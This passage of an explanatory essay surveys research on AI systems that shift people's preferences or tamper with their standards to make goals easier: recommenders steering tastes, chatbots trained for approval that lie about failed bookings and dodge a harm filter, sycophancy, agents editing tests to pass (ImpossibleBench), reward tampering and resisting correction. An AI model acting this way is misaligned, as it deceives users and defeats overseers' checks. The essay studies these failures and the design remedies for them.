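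The recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove the simulated users' tastes towards a single point, and the short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. When the recommendations were random, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. The researchers used the random case to estimate how tastes would develop without a recommender.

To measure how far a recommender had pushed its users, they asked how much the same users would have valued the same items with tastes they had developed in some safer way, such as under random recommendations:

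$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Suppose someone watches ten videos and values each at 9, but would have valued each at only 4 without the recommender's influence. Then $D$ is 10 × (9 − 4) = 50. An ordinary engagement score would include only the 9s, so the recommender would look successful. On the researchers' evaluation, which takes $D$ into account, the long-run recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one. The short-sighted one did 40% worse than a recommender they had penalised for shifting tastes.

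This experiment comes close to showing an agent that makes preferences easier to satisfy, but its users were simulated. The results depend on a model of how tastes change, which the researchers took from earlier work. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Some recommenders now in use are trained by reinforcement learning on real users' behaviour. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender whose training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61% and time spent in the app by 0.30% in live tests. The report argues that user feedback directly reflects real preferences and so reduces the risk that the system will exploit flaws in its reward. But if the recommender can change what users like, their feedback partly reflects its influence. Higher watch time could mean that it found better videos for people's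 existing tastes, or that it changed their tastes to ones its library could satisfy more easily.

### Language models trained for approval

Chatbots can learn from feedback in much the same way, but they can also argue. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model to produce more of what had earned good ratings and less of what had earned bad ones.

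Despite its safety training, the model learned harmful ways to win approval within a few rounds. In simulated therapy conversations, it encouraged drug use, violence or theft when users wanted to hear that these were fine. In another task, users were considering doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. The researchers concede that this task was unrealistic, because they had arranged for users to enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the model more highly.

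One of the tasks resembles talking people into wanting less. A user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned not to. Often it lied that the booking had gone through. It could also carry on as if it had never tried to book, and ask for more details. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip, asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

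The researchers then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The first model stopped lying but began steering users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

The model was therefore steering users to drop their requests, though not to replace them with easier ones. It had the same incentive as the river agent, since a user who no longer wants the flight has less reason to complain that there isn't one. However, the booking could never succeed, so the model never had to choose between booking the flight and talking the user out of wanting it. The ratings also don't show whether the users still wanted to travel. A simulated user might rate a tactful question about the weather more highly than an error message and still want the flight just as much.

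Such behaviour could be hard to notice. Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. It also scored about the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy). The experiments provide little evidence about long-term plans. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges, training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two.

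Meta has run a comparable experiment on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users attach to only about one message in a thousand. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version of the chatbot, the version trained most heavily for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its helpfulness score, measured by a separate model trained on expert ratings, fell by 16%.

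Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. This presumably didn't help users who had more to ask. Saying goodbye got the chatbot better ratings without meeting people's wants, and there is no sign that it changed those wants.

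Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious changes in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to flag conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. The usual cause was sycophancy, for example when the model confirmed a user's suspicion that colleagues or government agents were following them.

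In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values received fewer, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify them. Training a system on raw ratings would therefore give it some reward for distorting people's beliefs, as long as they didn't find out before rating the conversation.

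Developers don't usually train on raw ratings alone, though. They often train a preference model, which learns to score responses as people would, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it up to 32 responses to each of 360 difficult prompts and had it pick the best. This didn't much change how common potentially disempowering responses were, so the preference model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference for such responses nor corrected for it.

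In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found evidence that some users had adopted false beliefs or taken actions they regretted, but no evidence that users had made moral judgements at odds with their own values. They caution that their method could detect such a judgement only if the user noticed and regretted it within the same conversation. People whose wants have changed may feel no regret, like Alice when she is content with her fast food.

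### What people want after weeks of use

Researchers have to follow the same person over time to find out whether that person's wants have changed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults as they talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make the model warmer and more relationship-seeking with some participants, and colder and more formal with others.

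At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month people became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness increased faster with the warmer versions. Those versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in the future. Four weeks of conversations produced no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

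People wanted more of something they enjoyed less. Ratings after the first session would not have shown this, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run.

The trial is the best evidence here that using an AI can change what people want as well as their beliefs or ratings, but in this case people came to want more AI companionship, not less. An AI can also satisfy that want easily. If a lonely person stopped hoping for friends and hoped for more time with a chatbot instead, the chatbot would have an easier preference to meet. The trial doesn't show that anyone made this exchange, because a person can want more AI companionship and still want friends as much as before. It also doesn't show whether training for approval would produce the warmth, because the researchers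 set that themselves. They did find that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025.

### An experiment that would isolate the behaviour

None of these studies isolates a case in which an AI system lowers what people want because less is easier to provide. To test for this, researchers would need an agent that can do the whole job but gains by doing less of it, and they would need to show that this gain explains any change in what people want.

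In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants choose an e-book to receive, some with a search engine and some with an AI agent. Without telling participants, the researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored" and promoted those books. Because the selection was random, a preference for sponsored books couldn't be due to their being better.

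The same idea would work with penalties for an agent's work. Suppose 1,000 people each bring 100 damaged family photographs that they want an AI agent to restore. The agent's score is the owner's approval at the end minus a penalty for each photograph it restores. The penalty is normally 1 point, but for each person a computer picks 20 photographs at random and raises their penalty to 5 points. The owners don't know this. The agent can restore every photograph, but it may first discuss the list with the owner.

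The expensive photographs should matter to their owners as much as the others. If owners drop 40% of the expensive ones from their lists and only 15% of the rest, the 25-point difference must come from the agent's costs. A second group would work with an agent that has the same costs but is scored on whether it restores the photographs on the original list. That agent gains nothing by talking owners out of requests, so the difference in this group should be close to zero. Researchers should also test the model before training, in case it already discourages expensive requests because of habits it learned from human writing.

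The researchers would still have to find out what had changed in the owners. A month later, someone unconnected with the agent could offer to restore the dropped photographs for free. Owners who accept either still wanted them or want them again now that the mood has passed. Before the offer, the researchers could pick half the owners at random and correct any false or one-sided claims the agent had made to them. If these owners accept more often than the other half, the agent had influenced owners partly by changing what they believed. If owners who know the facts still refuse the expensive photographs more often than the cheap ones, the agent has probably changed what they want.

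Training such an agent on thousands of real people would be expensive and ethically difficult, as Williams and colleagues say of their own experiments. Researchers could instead train it on simulated owners and use real ones only for the final test. The free restoration would also give those owners back most of what the agent had talked them out of.

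## How a fixed outcome definition removes the incentive

In the imagined photograph experiment, the researchers scored the second group's agent against the owners' original list. Hibbard built a similar protection into a mathematical design in 2012, after noticing that an obvious way of scoring futures would give an AI a reason to change people's values.

### Judging the future by present values

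Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, describes an agent with a detailed model of the world and of everyone in it. To compare plans, the agent predicts the future each would lead to and estimates how much people would value what happens to them there. In Hibbard's first version, one person's score for a future is

$$u_d(z')\big(h_d(z')\big).$$

Here $d$ is a person and $z'$ is a possible future, written as a history of the modelled world up to some later time. The term $h_d(z')$ is what $d$ experiences in that history, and $u_d(z')$ is the utility function, ranging from 0 to 1, that expresses $d$'s values at the end of it. Because $z'$ determines both the experiences and the values used to evaluate them, the agent can raise the score by improving people's experiences or by giving them values that are easier to satisfy.

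Hibbard's correction replaces one symbol:

$$u_d(z_0)\big(h_d(z')\big).$$

The history $z_0$ stops at the moment the agent starts work. The agent still looks for a future in which people have good experiences, but it now judges those experiences by the values people held at the start.

Suppose Maria lives beside the polluted river. Today she would rate life with a clean river at 0.9 and life with a filthy one at 0.1, but after a campaign she would rate the filthy river at 0.95. Under the first formula, the campaign scores 0.95 and cleaning scores 0.9, so the agent campaigns. Under the second, the campaign scores 0.1 and cleaning still scores 0.9, so the agent cleans the river. The agent can change Maria's later values, but it can't change $u_d(z_0)$, which was set before the campaign. Her experiences in $z'$ also include the campaign itself, so if she dislikes the idea of an AI trying to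 change her opinions, the campaign scores even lower.

The same substitution removes the incentive to convert Bob. Over ten steps, converting him earned 800 points under real-time reward. Scored by his original preferences, converting him earns −1,000 and leaving him alone earns 100. The substitution also removes the problem of the missing constant for any one person, because the two scores being compared now come from the same function.

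Hibbard's agent runs two copies of its model to find out what today's Maria would think of a distant future. One contains Maria as she is now, and the other contains the world of $z'$. The agent connects them so that the modelled Maria can see and hear the future and rate it. Hibbard admits that the modelled Maria would be visualising this future rather than living in it, and that real people's values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. Maria could also rate a future highly after a short visit even though it would be miserable to live in.

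The agent then combines everyone's ratings. Leaving out its uncertainty about the present state of the world, the formula is

$$U(z') = \frac{1}{|D_0|} \sum_{d \in D_0} f\Big(u_d(z_0)\big(h_d(z')\big)\Big).$$

The function $f$ always rises, but less steeply at higher ratings, so the same improvement counts for more for someone at 0.2 than for someone at 0.8. $D_0$ is the set of people who exist when the agent starts work. The designers list these people explicitly, and $|D_0|$ is how many there are.

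Without a fixed list of people, the agent could raise the average by adding people who are easy to please. Ignoring $f$, suppose two people rate their lives at 0.4 and 0.6, for an average of 0.5. If the agent adds eight people who rate everything at 1, the average rises to 0.9, though the first two are no better off. If the list is fixed at the original two, the average stays at 0.5.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) calls the general problem "corrupting the reward generator" and proposes a utility function that judges outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. Hibbard doesn't prove that the design avoids every kind of unintended behaviour. He also thinks the agent should periodically update its values and its list of people, or it would keep serving values that people may have outgrown.

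### The river with a fixed target

The town by the river asked for pollution to be reduced to 10 units. If the designers fix that figure as the target, every successful plan has to clean up the full 90 units.

| Plan | Persuasion | Cleaning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Persuade the town to accept 60, then clean to 10 | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Persuade the town to accept 100, then clean to 10 | 30 | 90 | 120 |

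If removing one unit costs *c*, the three plans cost 90*c*, 5 + 90*c* and 30 + 90*c*, so the first costs the least for every value of *c*, not only values below 0.1. Even if the campaigns cost a tenth as much, the second and third plans would still cost 0.5 and 3 more than the first.

An agent that ignores costs and maximises its chance of success also cleans the river, because a campaign has no chance of reducing the pollution to 10.

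If campaigns were free, the agent would have no preference between cleaning alone and cleaning while also running a campaign. A fixed target removes the reward for persuading people to accept less, but it doesn't forbid persuasion. The agent may have other reasons to influence the town, such as getting households to pour less down their drains.

### Applying a standard or predicting a score

Writing down a fixed target is not enough if the agent can raise its score by tampering with it. Suppose the target is part of a scoring program that returns 100 minus the river's pollution. The agent can reduce the pollution to 10 and score 90, or it can rewrite the program to return 100 regardless of the pollution.

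Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that agents built on reinforcement learning will tend to do the second kind of thing. Such an agent predicts how much reward each plan will bring and picks the plan with the highest prediction. Dewey proposed "observation-utility" agents, which apply a utility function directly to the futures they predict. The alignment researcher Abram Demski explains in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that a reinforcement-learning agent tries to predict what its scoring subsystem will output, while Dewey's kind uses its current subsystem to assess plans.

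In the river case, the first kind of agent predicts that the program will output 90 if it cleans the river and 100 if it rewrites the program, so it rewrites the program. A Dewey-style agent uses today's program to evaluate the future in which it has rewritten the program. The river still contains 100 units in that future, so today's program outputs 0, and the agent cleans the river instead.

This works because the program measures pollution. If it measured how content the town was at the end, a Dewey-style agent would leave the program alone and campaign to change what the town wanted. Demski calls tampering with the scorer the "easy problem" of wireheading and this kind of influence the "hard problem". It is hard because designers have to define how much a person likes a plan, and whatever definition they choose is usually open to manipulation. Hibbard's substitution deals with one part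 of the hard problem by using the person's values from a specified date. The incentive disappears altogether only if the agent judges the future by its present standard and that standard doesn't depend on anything the agent can make easier to satisfy.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) proves a version of this result for agents that can change their own utility functions. Its example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. A bug in the interface lets the AI submit a command that permanently sets its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board.

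They compare agents that differ in how they value the future. A "hedonistic" agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have then:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{k+1}(\text{history up to } k)\right].$$

A "realistic" agent values every future moment by the function it has now:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{t}(\text{history up to } k)\right].$$

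In both, $t$ is the present step, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over what might happen, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count less. The realistic agent also takes into account that its future self will act on whatever utility function it has by then.

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and good chess earns an average of 0.6 per step, playing well has a total value of 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6. For the hedonistic agent, the command is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no plan can beat it. The realistic agent reasons that its future self would have no motive to win. If careless play earned 0.1 per step, the command would be worth only 1 by the agent's present function, so it keeps playing chess.

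Everitt and colleagues also describe an "ignorant" agent, which uses its present function but assumes that its future self will behave as it does now. It values a plan the same whether or not the plan involves rewriting the agent, so it might damage its own goals by accident. Only the realistic agent is safe. Everitt and colleagues prove that, whichever optimal plan it follows, any changes it makes to itself will leave it acting optimally by its original function.

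The hedonistic agent changes its own standard, as the river agent changes the town's, and the remedy is again to judge outcomes by the present standard instead of a later one. But Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out the chess player altering the chess program to report a win. The realistic agent would also resist correction. If the designers typed 10 when they meant 1, the agent would have a reason to stop them from fixing the mistake.

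### When a user corrects the agent

Resistance to correction matters more when an agent learns from people, because user feedback is supposed to change the agent's goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a small grid game. The designers want the agent to push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself.

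An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive uses those squares to make both objects valuable, then collects both. This is the grid-world version of feedback tampering, in which an agent influences how people train or update its reward function.

The agent can instead judge the future by its current reward function, but the result depends on how it handles later changes to that function. One design plans for those changes. It predicts that a correction would make its future self stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. Another design plans as if its current function would always guide it. It doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, so it receives the correction when it passes the user and then collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues recommend the first design when protecting the function from accidents matters most, and the second when letting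 the user change it matters more.

The second design gets the right answer here only under two assumptions. The reward function must score the state of the world, not what later reward functions will be, and it must affect the world only through the agent's actions. A program inside a computer might roughly satisfy the second assumption, but a town's opinion doesn't. Residents who have come to accept dirty water may also stop reporting spills or voting for cleaning budgets, which affects the river. Their opinions therefore still matter to an agent that depends on them, even if it is not trying to win their approval. Everitt and colleagues also examine agents that stay uncertain about the intended goal and treat feedback as evidence of it.

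### What a definition has to settle

"Reduce the pollution to 10" leaves a lot for people to decide later. A fuller definition might say that the county laboratory will sample the water below the bridge on the first Monday of every month next year, using the method it uses today. The agent would succeed if no sample contained more than 10 units, the limit that the residents on the town register voted for on 1 March. A judge from another county would settle disputes according to what the residents meant on that date.

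The table shows what can happen when each part alone is missing. The costs are invented and use the same scale as before, with honest cleaning at 90.

| Part | If the definition says only | What the agent can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | "A clean river" | Convince the town that clean means clear, and filter out the silt | 20 |
| Measure | "10 units by whatever test the town uses" | Convince the town to adopt a test that detects a tenth of the pollution | 5 |
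| Threshold | "A level the town accepts" | Convince the town to accept 100 | 30 |
| People and date | "The limit most residents want when the work ends" | Attract newcomers who don't mind dirty water until they are the majority | 25 |
| Interpreter | "10 units, as the mayor understands it at the end" | Convince the mayor that this means 10 above a typical river's 50, and clean to 60 | 45 |

All five plans are cheaper than cleaning the river to 10, so each gap gives the agent its incentive back.

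Showing an agent labelled examples of the result, instead of writing the result down, can leave it ambiguous. Demski considers an agent that learns what "building a bridge" means from cases that people have labelled. The labels fit the intended meaning, but they also fit the hypothesis that the phrase means producing the situations people recorded and labelled as bridge-building. More labelled cases can't separate the two, because each new case fits both. Demski suggests asking people about cases in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything, though they would need to understand the agent's model of those worlds.

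Agents can also interfere with a measure without persuading anyone. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Their main remedy, which they credit to Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's best estimate of where the car is, not the raw GPS reading. If the agent knows that it has faked the signal, its estimate won't place the car any closer to its destination. This works only if the reward function can interpret the estimate correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has made progress. For the river, sending samples to an independent laboratory is simpler.

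A definition needs a date for the measurement as well as a date for the preferences. Otherwise the agent could wait for a flood to dilute the pollution for a day and then declare success. The town register serves the same purpose as Hibbard's list of people.

Interpretation is the hardest part to fix in advance, because no definition covers every case. Somebody may have to decide whether a sample counts if a lorry overturned on the bridge that morning. If that person goes by what seems reasonable at the end, the agent can try to change what seems reasonable. Having them go by what the residents meant on 1 March limits this, as does choosing someone the agent doesn't talk to. But the judge still has opinions, so the protection is weaker than when the outcome is defined by a number.

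### Locked tests in software

Programmers write many of their standards as tests, small programs that check whether the main program gives the right outputs, so software is a good place to see what AI agents do when they can change the standard. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counted as cheating.

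GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on a set of 349 realistic tasks in which one altered test required a wrong result, and 54% of the time when the altered tests contradicted each other. It cheated only 2.9% of the time on a set of 103 self-contained programming problems with one wrong test each. On the tasks with contradictory tests, editing the tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods.

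Zhong and colleagues then limited the agents' access to the tests. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from changing the standard while still letting them use the tests in honest work. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests, but models could still write programs that passed the wrong tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

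A third change let the agent stop and flag a task for a human. On the tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Flagging a task is like telling Ruth honestly that some letters are illegible, and without that option, an agent that can't meet a fixed standard can only fail or cheat.

These results show that locking a standard protects it better than an explicit instruction to leave it alone. They come from 2025 models on tasks the models couldn't complete honestly, so they don't measure how often agents alter a standard they could meet.

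Even a locked test covers only what its author thought to check. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured what such tests miss on 30 larger projects, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set combined those features the way real users would. For a database, a visible test might check one command, while a hidden test might use several in a single query. The written specification required all the behavior tested in both sets.

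Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its search for solutions. The gap grew with project size. It was at most 21 points in projects under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points in projects over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Giving agents more attempts to improve their work didn't reliably close the gap.

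Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too strong. Weaker models had larger gaps, and some of them may just have failed to make the parts of a big program work together. In either case, an agent that stops when it meets the measure in an outcome definition may leave undone whatever that measure misses, and people will still see a perfect score.

### Locked theorem statements

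Mathematics allows a tighter definition, because a theorem covers every case it mentions, while tests check only a sample. Mathematicians can write a theorem in a language such as Lean, whose core program, the kernel, then checks each step of a proof. But according to *AXLE* (2026), which describes tools for checking AI-written proofs, a file can pass Lean's ordinary checks even though it "proves a weakened or restated version of the theorem". Weakening the theorem makes the goal easier to meet, just as talking the town into accepting 60 does.

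Several tools now close this gap by comparing the theorem an AI has proved with the one it was asked to prove. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) keeps a compiled copy of the original statement in storage that the AI can't reach. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a checker called Comparator, which requires the two statements to be identical. It also checks the definitions behind the statement, so an AI can't keep the wording and change what the words mean. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, which prevents an AI from assuming what it was supposed to prove.

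Under these rules, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open conjectures, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each attempt. The models could prove or disprove a conjecture but couldn't replace it with another. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. GPT-6 Astra's remaining 66 attempts reached the spending limit without an accepted proof. If the models could have chosen which theorems to prove, they would surely have succeeded more often, but mathematicians would have learned much less from the results.

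Someone still had to decide what each conjecture meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI agent's work on an Erdős problem about the density of a set of numbers. "Density" has several meanings, and the agent disproved the claim under one and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. For their own test, Bloom chose one reading of each ambiguous problem in advance, usually the hardest, so the models could not pick an easier one afterwards.

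Leaving a definition to the solver has similar effects. Comparator lets the person who sets a task leave parts of it blank for the solver to fill in. In an example on Lean's page about the tool, the task asks for a large number and a proof that it is greater than 37. The checker accepts 38 because it meets that condition, so a person who wants a number in the millions needs to specify that in the task.

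Matching statements also keeps the definition short enough for people to check. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts its main theorems and the definitions they need into 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the whole project. The equivalent file in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) has 30 lines. A mathematician can read such a file without following the proof, and Comparator confirms that the proof establishes the theorems stated in the file. Buyers of other complicated work could likewise have people agree on a short definition and a machine check the long result against it.

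The checkers are fairly reliable. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested AI models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. One checker accepted 147 of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions. A second checker, Comparator, rejected five of these, where the original statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two more that the first had run out of resources to verify, for a total of 144.

Mistakes in the statements are more common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. Automated checks flagged 4,833 possible defects and mechanically confirmed 398 of them, including false theorems and theorems that were true for trivial reasons. Other statements had lost a condition or become easier in translation. The kernel can't catch these errors because it checks only whether the proof fits the statement. Results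 on corrected problems showed that the defects had made some AI systems look better than they were and others worse.

Adamczewski thinks some of the 492 statements are probably wrong too, and that wrong statements are likely to be easier to settle than correct ones. If so, an AI that tries every problem will succeed more often on the ones where people wrote down something they didn't mean.

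## Learning what people want without steering the answer

Few people could write down everything they want from an assistant, even though a town can give the limit for its river in units and a mathematician can state a conjecture in a few lines of Lean. People leave some of what they want unsaid, as in Russell's example of the coffee errand, and some of it they don't know themselves. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell said he doesn't know whether he would love durian or find it disgusting, as different people do, because he has never tried the fruit. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) concludes that designers have very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly for use outside the laboratory, and he notes that people granted three wishes by a genie always use the third to undo the first two.

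The agent could instead learn the goal from people while it works. What it learns then depends partly on what it asks, whom it asks and when. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes several ways an agent could get a convenient answer without lying, such as asking people when they are tired or wording a question ambiguously. People also react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person and to pushing that person in front of it, though the two cases are formally alike. An agent generalising from people's answers can therefore ask about whichever case supports the rule it would find easier to follow.

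### Cake or death

Armstrong's forum post *Cake, or death!*, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, illustrates the problem with simple arithmetic. An agent considers two goals equally likely to be right. One gives it a point for every cake it bakes, and the other gives it a point for every death it causes. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which goal is right without giving anything up, and the answer will settle the question.

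The agent should choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid e, a) \sum_{u} u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w).$$

Here $w$ is a way the world might turn out, $e$ is the evidence so far, and $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct goal. The formula scores each possible world by the goals likely to be correct in that world. Early versions made a small substitution, using $P(C(u) \mid e, a)$, the probability that a goal is correct given what the agent knows before it hears any answer.

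With that substitution, both goals keep a probability of 0.5 throughout the calculation. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The answers are equally likely, so asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

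This agent knows that it will act on the programmer's answer, but it scores those later acts by the half-and-half values it has now. Judging the future by present values protected the river and Bob because those values were the ones the agent was supposed to serve. In this case the present values are only a guess, so the same rule protects the guess from correction.

The original formula fixes this fault. In a world where the programmer says "cake", the cake goal is certainly correct, so the cake is worth a full point. In a world where the programmer says "death", three deaths are worth 3. Asking is now worth (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

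But suppose the AI has already worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will certainly make one cake and score 1 point. If it stays silent, its values remain split and three deaths still score 1.5.

| Version | Value of asking | Value of not asking | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive formula | 1 | 1.5 | The agent scores its later acts by its present guess |
| Repaired, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 | Nothing; it asks |
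| Repaired, answer predictably "cake" | 1 | 1.5 | Hearing the answer changes its values, but knowing the answer does not |

The agent in the last row scores its later acts correctly but learns incorrectly, because it treats the programmer's view as relevant only once the programmer has spoken. If it doesn't ask, it can go on counting death as half right, and death is the easier goal. If the agent could make three cakes but cause only one death, the same fault would make it too eager to ask. Hearing "cake" would be worth 3 points and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 points to hear an answer it already knew.

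One commenter objected that an agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" already has the evidence it needs. The reply was that the agent's formula counts only what actually happens, and in the world where it doesn't ask, nobody says anything. The commenter then suggested describing a world by everything that would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies. The programmer's opinion would then be part of the world whether or not the agent asked, which seems to remove the problem.

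### What the agent may expect to learn

Armstrong's remedy is a condition on the learning process. For every goal $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

The AI's actions must not, on average, raise or lower the probability that a given goal is correct. The same rule holds for ordinary evidence. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of an illness might order a test that is equally likely to move that estimate to 50% or to 10%, which average 30%. If the doctor were sure the test would move it to 50%, the estimate should already be 50%.

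The agent that foresees the answer "cake" breaks the condition, because asking would raise the probability of the cake goal to 1 while silence would leave it at 0.5. To satisfy the condition, it has to treat cake as certainly correct before it asks. It then bakes the cake whether or not it asks, earns 1 point, and gains nothing by staying silent. The condition still lets the agent learn. When it doesn't know the answer, asking moves the probability to either 0 or 1, and the average stays at 0.5.

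Armstrong found that this condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of either cake or death but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It plans to make the easier one, for an expected 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. The agent also knows that a reliable informant would tell it that the harder one is the right goal. If it listened, it would make one of the harder thing and get 1 point, so it avoids the informant. It does this even though the condition holds, since cake and death are equally likely to be right whether or not it listens.

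He therefore strengthened the condition to cover every fact $h$ that the agent might learn:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h).$$

If listening would rule out the death goal in the case where death is easy, the agent must already rule it out in that case, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen. Armstrong admitted that he didn't know how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful unless designers limit which facts it covers.

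### A child with two parents

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these conditions into two definitions. A learning process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's experience only provides evidence about those facts. In symbols,

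$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is the agent's complete history of actions and observations, and $\mu$ is a possible environment. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about $\mu$, but they don't appear in $P(R \mid \mu)$.

Their example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child will ask one parent and treat the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so it brings a reward of 10, and medicine brings 1. Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what the parents are likely to say:

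- If the parents certainly agree, but are equally likely to favour either career, learning is uninfluenceable. There is one family opinion, and asking either parent reveals it.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, learning is unriggable but influenceable. The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides the career.
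- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", learning is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

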